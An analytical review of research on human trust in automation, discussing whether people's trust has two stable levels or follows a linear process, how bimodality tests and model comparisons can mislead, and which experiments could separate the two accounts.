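An older simulation provides some support for displays. In 2006, Gao, Lee and Zhang used Gao and Lee's model of individual decisions to simulate a supply chain whose members decided whether to rely on automation and whether to cooperate with each other. Sharing information about performance improved both reliance and cooperation. This makes sense because a company that sees only its partner's late deliveries can't tell whether the partner is uncooperative or has relied on a bad forecast. But simulated people take in whatever information they receive, so the result can't show that real operators would pay attention to a display.

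The evidence from people concerns individuals. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people tended to trust an automated aid before using it. After working with it, they trusted it less and underused it, even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this underuse, even though it did not show the aid's individual decisions.

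Such a display should also help teams if members read it. It gives everyone the same evidence, including those who never use the automation, so it can both bring teammates' levels of trust closer together and correct a shared mistake. In the minimal model, showing results on about 16% of the occasions when the automation isn't used removes the lower level of trust for one person. The same share is enough for a team that has agreed to distrust the automation, because a team's shared levels of trust are the same as an individual's.

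The case for debriefs is weaker. They would let teammates pool their experience, which helps when each has seen only a few trials. But they could also let one distrustful member influence the others, and in Duan's experiment distrust spread more easily than trust. If debriefs mainly increase teammates' influence on each other, they could move a team from the middle row of the earlier table to the bottom one, where everyone on a team agrees and half of the teams are wrong.

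Nols and colleagues propose that psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without embarrassment or punishment, lets teams benefit from such disagreements. They base this on research with human teams, where psychological safety can help conflict lead to better decisions, and offer no data on trust in AI. Their argument also depends on team members having different information or reasons to share. If everyone has stopped using the automation, even a frank discussion will produce no new evidence about it. Starting a debrief with the automation's record, including what it would have done when nobody used it, would supply that evidence before members hear each other's opinions.

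## How can two stable levels be told apart from a linear process?

If a person has one stable level of trust, their trust returns to it after any disturbance, but if they have two, it returns after a small disturbance and moves to the other level after a large one. Most trust experiments don't include such disturbances, so researchers have to judge from the shape of the ratings, and a linear process can produce most of the same shapes.

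### Linear routes to two peaks

Lasting differences between people are the simplest route, as with the sceptics and enthusiasts whose trust drifts towards 3 and 8. Changing conditions can do the same within one person. In the driving model by Jeevanandam and Jain, trust follows

*T*(*k*+1) = *a* *T*(*k*) + *b* *d*(*k*) + *c*

where *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Trust heads for (*b* + *c*)/(1 − *a*) in construction zones and for *c*/(1 − *a*) on the rest of the route. With invented values of 0.98 for *a*, −0.006 for *b* and 0.016 for *c*, these levels are 0.5 and 0.8. A driver who spent several minutes at a time in each setting would produce two clusters of ratings, although trust has only one level under any given conditions.

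A threshold between trust and use creates a split in behaviour. In this model, high enough trust makes a driver use the automation, but the threshold varies from driver to driver. If perceived risk and workload play no part, two drivers with trust of 0.9 and 0.5 and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, respectively, both use the automation, while a third with trust of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 does not. Treating use as a measure of trust would rank the third driver below the second, even though the third trusts the automation more.

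Rating scales can also create peaks, because they have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose people's underlying trust follows a single bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. About 20% of people would fall below 0 and another 20% above 100. They have to answer 0 or 100 instead, so the ratings pile up at both ends. Peaks at the limits of a scale are therefore weaker evidence of two levels than peaks inside it.

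The type of rating scale may matter too. *Multimodality and skewness in emotion time series* reanalysed repeated emotion ratings from 835 people in seven studies. Many people's ratings had a distribution with more than one peak, and this was more likely in studies with a slider than in those with a Likert scale, which has a few fixed options.

### Models that allow only high and low trust

Some models have two levels of trust because their designers put them there. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023), a model from Purdue University, a person's trust is either low or high at any moment, and so is their self-confidence. An earlier model by Akash, Jain and Misu treats trust and workload in the same way. (The first author of the 2023 model is a different Williams from the one who developed the switched linear model.)

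The data came from 340 people who played ten rounds of an online game in which they steered a penguin past six obstacles. Before each round, they chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", which multiplied their mouse input by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5. The factor changed after the fifth round. The model's 152 parameters include the chance of moving from each state to the others and the chance of using the assistant in each state.

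Some of these states look very stable. For a self-confident player whose results had just improved with a factor below 1, low trust had a 99.90% chance of staying low and high trust had a 95.97% chance of staying high. But a 0.10% chance of leaving low trust implies an average stay of 1,000 rounds, far longer than the ten rounds each person played. In the same circumstances, players with low trust and low self-confidence had a 99.81% chance of moving to high trust.

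Any slowly changing quantity also looks sticky once an analyst cuts it into two categories. If linear trust has a bell-shaped distribution and successive ratings have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the next rating falls on the same side of the median is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The chance of staying in the same category is 86% with a correlation of 0.9 and 95% with a correlation of 0.99. A high chance of staying therefore doesn't show that the category is a stable level.

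Williams and colleagues fitted the Purdue model to people's choices and self-confidence ratings, not their trust ratings. They then labeled states "high trust" if people in them were more likely to use the assistant. A jump in modeled trust may therefore arise because people can only turn the assistant on or off.

To check the model, the researchers split the actual trust ratings at the median. The model distinguished the high half from the low half with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Splitting at the median gives a high and a low half whatever the distribution, so this result provides no evidence that people's trust has two levels. It may still be useful for a machine that has to decide when to intervene.

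### Testing for two peaks

Researchers first have to establish that the ratings have two peaks. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) note in *Good things peak in pairs* that psychologists have several tools for this but no clear gold standard.

The best-known test that doesn't assume a particular shape is Hartigan's dip test. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of ratings at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If it has two peaks, the curve also has a flatter stretch between them. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could have. Its maximum is 0.25, which it reaches if half of the people answer exactly 2 and the other half exactly 9.

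To test whether a dip is larger than chance would produce, the analyst compares it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the flattest distribution that still counts as single-peaked. The test assumes the ratings are independent. Twelve ratings from each of 24 people violate this assumption, so the analyst should use one rating per person or test each person's series separately, allowing for the correlation between successive ratings. Whole-number scales also leave gaps between the possible answers, which can show up as dips in the test.

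The dip test misses many real splits. In a simulation with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test reliably detected two equal bell-shaped groups only when their averages were at least about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Two peaks already appear when the averages are just over two standard deviations apart. With two dozen people, the groups would have to be much further apart for the test to detect them reliably.

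Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip* that the test has the opposite problem in very large samples, where it rejects a single peak because of trivial irregularities. They propose a standardised score, which is the observed dip minus its average in uniform samples of the same size, divided by the standard deviation in those samples. The score makes results from different sample sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't measure only how divided people are. When there really are two peaks, it grows with the square root of the sample size, so a sample four times as large with the same split would have about twice the score.

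Mixture models are more sensitive than the dip test but assume more. The analyst fits one bell-shaped group to the data, then two, and checks whether the second improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) applied both methods to the same data on star clusters. The mixture test gave a 99.998% probability of two groups, while the dip test gave 90%.

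The greater sensitivity is useful only if the groups are bell-shaped. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, warns that two bell curves generally fit a single skewed group better than one. Ratings of trust in a reliable machine are often skewed, with most near the top of the scale and a few much lower. Fitting a mixture model can then produce a "low-trust group" that is only the tail of the high-trust group.

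The bimodality coefficient, a third measure, has the same weakness. *The Affective Ising Model*, which concerns emotions, gives the formula

*BC* = (*m*₃² + 1) / (*m*₄ + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)))

where *m*₃ is the skewness, *m*₄ the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) and *n* the sample size. Values above 5/9, or about 0.556, suggest two peaks. But suppose trust runs from 0 to 1 and ratings become steadily more common towards the top, in proportion to the cube of the rating. They have an average of 0.8 and a single peak at the ceiling, yet in a large sample the coefficient is 0.57.

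Even a convincing pair of peaks wouldn't establish two stable levels, because these tests use only the distribution of ratings. A mixture of sceptics and enthusiasts can pass all of them. Feedback can also produce two peaks without keeping people at either level. *Nonlatching positive feedback enables robust bimodality* reports this for gene expression, where "nonlatching" means that the feedback doesn't hold the system in the state it has reached.

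### Why averages, short experiments and good fits don't settle it

Average trust can be the same under both accounts. Some time after a failure, a group in which half the people have recovered and the rest never will can have the same average as a group in which everyone is recovering slowly through a linear process.

Average use has the same drawback. *The Impact of Automation Conditions on Reliance Dynamics and Decision-Making* notes that researchers have mostly treated reliance as a summary measure. The study followed operators' decisions over time and found that those who performed poorly switched less often and tended to stay with the automation even when it was working badly. Long periods in one mode can therefore reflect either stable trust or reluctance to switch.

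Short experiments make it hard to distinguish slow recovery from no recovery. Suppose that when a person's trust departs from its usual level, a fraction ρ = 0.9 of the gap remains at the next rating. As a rough guide, the standard error of ρ estimated from *n* ratings is √((1 − ρ²)/*n*). With ten ratings, a 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 1.17, so a shock might lose half its effect in less than two ratings or never fade. With a hundred ratings, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, which still allows a half-life of three to 47 ratings.

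These figures assume no measurement error in the ratings. In simulations for *Characterizing the dynamics, reactivity and controllability of moods in depression*, noisier measurements made it harder to recover the true parameters, while longer series made it easier. Ratings at the floor of a scale may also cause error, and *Skewness and Staging* investigates whether they bias the carry-over in first-order linear models.

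The way people give ratings can also make smooth changes look like jumps. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, let 65 people move a trust slider whenever they liked while a simulated robot arm stowed cargo. Participants moved it during only 556 of 2,061 grasps, mostly at the end of a group of four grasps. The slider stayed where it was between ratings, so a plot of its position would show flat stretches and sudden steps even if trust had changed gradually.

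A good fit doesn't settle the question either, because a process with two stable levels behaves almost linearly near each of them. In the minimal feedback model with *k* = 10 and *A* = 0.9, a small disturbance near the upper level fades as it would in a linear model with an *s* about 17% smaller. If nothing pushes trust far from that level, both models will fit the ratings almost equally well.

A model can also fit the data used to build it but predict new data badly. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted their model to each driver's whole drive, and for 13 of the 16 drivers it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. For three of those 13, it predicted no switches at all. For the seven drivers whom the model described best, they then fitted it to the first half of the drive and predicted the second. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, but it fell from 91% in the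 whole-drive fit to 41% for one driver and from 84% to 36% for another.

### The shock test

A more informative experiment disturbs people's trust and then restores the original conditions. Suppose one person's trust follows a linear process and has settled at 0.8, while another's follows the minimal feedback model and has settled at 0.88. A run of failures lowers both to 0.3, after which the machine works as well as before. The table shows their trust with *s* = 0.5, both after this shock and after a milder one that lowers trust only to 0.6.

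| Steps after the shock | Linear, from 0.3 | Two levels, from 0.3 | Linear, from 0.6 | Two levels, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

In the linear model, the distance between trust and 0.8 halves at each step, shrinking from 0.5 to 0.016 in five steps. In the feedback model, trust recovers after the milder shock because it stays above the divide at 0.5, but the larger shock pushes it below the divide, and it keeps falling until it settles near 0.12. An experimenter who used only mild shocks could therefore conclude that the person had only one stable level.

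Slow linear recovery can look like a second stable level. With *s* = 0.05, the linear person's trust would be at 0.41 after five steps and would need 63 steps to come within 0.02 of its old level. The direction of change after the shock is more informative than its size, because the linear person's trust is rising while the other person's is falling.

The shock may also change the level to which trust returns in a linear process. Someone who has seen a controller fail in a new and alarming way may reasonably decide that it is worse than they thought. Their trust might then settle at 0.5 even though the process has no second stable level.

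Varying the size of the shock would help tell the two explanations apart. If people simply learn from the shock, a slightly larger one should cause a slightly larger lasting loss of trust. If trust has two stable levels, shocks below some threshold should cause almost no lasting loss, while shocks above it should cause a large loss. The threshold will vary between people, so the experimenter has to look for it in each person's results.

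An impressive demonstration can serve as an upward shock, which tests whether low trust is stable too.

### Experiments that separate the two accounts

Randomising participants' early experience removes the main rival explanation, that people who end up distrustful were different from the start. The experimenter randomly assigns half of the participants to a good first session and half to a bad one, then lets everyone use the same machine. Suppose trust is 0.6 after the good session and 0.4 after the bad one, with *s* = 0.1 per trial. After 20 more trials, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02 in the linear model but grows to 0.58 in the feedback model.

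A lasting gap doesn't show that there are two stable levels. With *k* = 4, the feedback model has only one, but the gap would still be about 0.13 after those 20 trials. A gap that grows is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the same person could settle at either level. A gap that closes doesn't rule out two stable levels, because the bad session may have left everyone above the divide.

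In another design, the experimenter lowers the machine's reliability in small steps and then raises it again through the same steps. If trust follows a linear process, it lags behind the change, so at any given reliability it is higher on the way down than on the way up. The lag is roughly the speed of the change divided by *s*. If the input changes by 0.01 per trial and *s* is 0.1, the lag is about 0.1, and the gap between the two directions is about 0.2. If the input changes ten times more slowly, the gap shrinks to about 0.02.

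With two stable levels, the gap between trust on the way down and trust on the way up remains however slowly reliability changes. In the feedback model, if *A* slowly falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and rises again, trust at *A* = 0.8 is 0.74 on the way down and 0.11 on the way up. But at 0.001 per trial, the round trip takes 400 trials, and people may get bored or respond less to each new result. It may be more practical to stop at a middle level of reliability in each direction and wait to see whether the two values of trust converge.

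To test whether people remain distrustful because they don't use the machine, an experimenter can wait until someone has stopped using it, make them use it for a while, and then give them back the choice. In the feedback model, if *s* is 0.1, a person whose trust starts at 0.12 and who has to use a good machine every time crosses 0.5 on the seventh trial. After five forced trials, their trust is 0.44 and falls again once they are free to choose. After ten, it is 0.63 and continues to rise. In the linear model, a person's trust returns to the same personal level after either period.

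Forced use could be misleading because the instruction itself may signal that the experimenter approves of the machine, or may annoy people. A lasting recovery in trust is also possible with a single stable level, if distrust had persisted only because the person had no new evidence. In that case, five forced trials would also have a lasting effect, so the experimenter should try several lengths of forced use.

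The feedback loop also predicts that distrust depends on people not seeing how the automation would have performed. To test this, an experimenter can randomly assign people working by hand to see, or not see, what an automatic controller would have done. With a good controller, the lower peak should form only among people who can't see its results. If the peaks instead come from lasting differences in how people respond to the same evidence, they should appear in both groups.

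The display could raise trust for other reasons, such as by making the system look more professional. People may also ignore it. Both problems are easier to detect if some participants see a display of a poor controller's results. Their trust should fall if they are reading the results, but rise if any display is enough to impress them.

The last design tests whether trust recovers more slowly near a tipping point. As the machine gets worse, the upper valley in the feedback model becomes shallower, so trust takes longer to return after a small shock. With *s* = 0.1, trust regains half of a small loss in about 8 trials at *A* = 0.9, 14 at 0.80 and 26 at 0.78, just before the upper level vanishes. In the linear model, regaining half takes about 7 trials at any reliability.

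Slower recovery also has other causes. In Guo and Yang's tally, people respond less to each result as they gain experience, so their trust would recover more slowly late in a session even if the machine did not change. The experimenter should therefore vary the order in which people encounter the reliability levels. A feedback loop too weak to create two stable levels can also slow recovery, so slower recovery is better evidence of feedback than of two levels.

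*A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* advises researchers to match the interval between measurements to the speed of the change they hope to detect. If trust were rated every 25 trials, a recovery with a half-life of eight trials would be nearly complete before the second rating.

### Fair comparisons between models

Data from such experiments still need to be used to compare the nonlinear model with a strong linear one. A linear model that gives everyone the same level is too weak for this comparison because it can't explain lasting differences between people. *Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series* describes a stronger one, which sorts people into classes and gives each class its own linear equations. Such a model can produce two peaks in the distribution of trust across people, but under steady conditions it can't keep the same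 person's trust at 0.88 after one history and at 0.12 after another.

The model comparison must also allow for two stable levels. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted their trust equation, they required the carry-over *a* to lie between −1 and 1, so each driver's trust could have only one stable level under given conditions. Vanhasbroeck (2024) similarly criticizes most computational models of emotion for failing to account for features such as several peaks.

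Each model should be tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. A fair test gives every model the same first few ratings from a new person and scores how well it predicts the rest. The test data should include shocks or randomised starts. Without them, the two-level and linear models both mostly predict that people who start with low trust will stay low, so their scores will be close.

Williams and colleagues tested the Purdue model by repeatedly fitting it to half of the players and scoring it on the other half. The average log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which higher is better, was −1,770.9. It varied little between splits, which they took as a sign that the model didn't overfit. A more relevant check for overfitting is to compare this score with the fit to all the players, which was −3,446.4, or about −1,723 per half. Predictions for new people were therefore somewhat worse,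 but not drastically.

A model with more parameters can fit the data better by matching noise. The AIC corrects for this by subtracting one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. The Purdue model has 152 parameters, so a model with 12 would tie with it at a log-likelihood of −3,586.4, which is 140 units below the Purdue model's. Williams and colleagues didn't make this comparison with a linear model of trust. They compared their model's predictions of reliance with those of a rule based on trust minus self-confidence, which scored 0.58 against the model's 0.72. The rule used only the current ratings, while the model also updated its estimates from each person's choices.

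Researchers should first test the comparison on simulated data, where they know the right answer. They can simulate one group of people with two stable levels of trust and another with lasting differences between people but a linear process, using the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise as in the real experiment, and then fit both models to each group. If the comparison favors the linear model 40% of the time when the data came from the bistable one, the same result on real data is weak evidence for a linear process.

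Psychologists have used this method on other processes. *Recovering Within-Person Dynamics from Psychological Time Series* generates data from an invented emotion system and tries to recover the system from them. *Modelling non‐linear psychological processes* includes a cusp process that switches between levels, and compares flexible methods with models that have the correct equation. This comparison shows how much of the error comes from noisy data and how much from the wrong model.

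### What two recent nonlinear models add

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* examines whether some nonlinearity improves predictions of trust. But its test on the 51 supervisors' second session compared only individual, group and population versions of the same switched linear model. The test didn't include an ordinary linear model, so it can't show whether the switching improved the predictions.

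The comparison also used the largest error for any one person. If each group model was scored only on its own members, the smallest group had an advantage, because the largest error among four people is usually smaller than the largest among 51.

For the population as a whole, the fitted carry-over was 1.00 after both good and bad performance, but any value from 0.995 to 1.005 rounds to that. At 0.995, half of a disturbance disappears in 138 steps, while at 1 the disturbance never fades. We therefore can't tell from the published figure whether the average supervisor's trust returned to any level. Adding a second past value of trust to the model made little difference to the predictions, which suggests that using only one past value was not the main problem.

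*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest model, which uses brain activity. Ten people monitored simulated satellites with the help of four autonomous systems, one per day. They rated their trust every 30 seconds while 62 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from the recordings.

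| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear dynamic | 0.600 | 0.123 |
| Linear dynamic | 0.489 | 0.128 |
| Linear, no memory | 0.364 | 0.170 |

The nonlinear model's correlation was significantly higher than the linear dynamic model's (*p* = 0.0021), but the difference in error was not significant (*p* = 0.297). Qin and colleagues averaged each person's results before testing them, so they didn't treat repeated analyses of ten people as a larger sample. But they tested the models on new trials from the same ten people, so we can't tell from this test how well the models would predict anyone else.

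The improvement is little evidence for or against two stable levels, because the hidden process that changes over time is linear in both dynamic models. The nonlinear part maps brain activity to that process and the process to trust ratings. A better mapping can improve predictions even if each person's trust has a single stable level.

Qin and colleagues also found that high and low trust occupied separate regions in a map of the hidden states. But they defined high and low as the top and bottom 30% of each person's ratings, leaving out the middle 40%. The mapping method also used these labels and favoured maps that separated the two categories. The separation appeared even in their example of stable trust, where the ratings spanned only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

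In the most changeable example, one person's ratings spanned 0.76 of the scale within a single trial of about 11 minutes. The ratings moved by more than 0.2 on average from one report to the next, whereas someone with two stable levels and modest noise would stay near one level for long periods. Such rapid swings fit a person who reacts strongly to each new result at least as well as they fit a person who switches between two levels.
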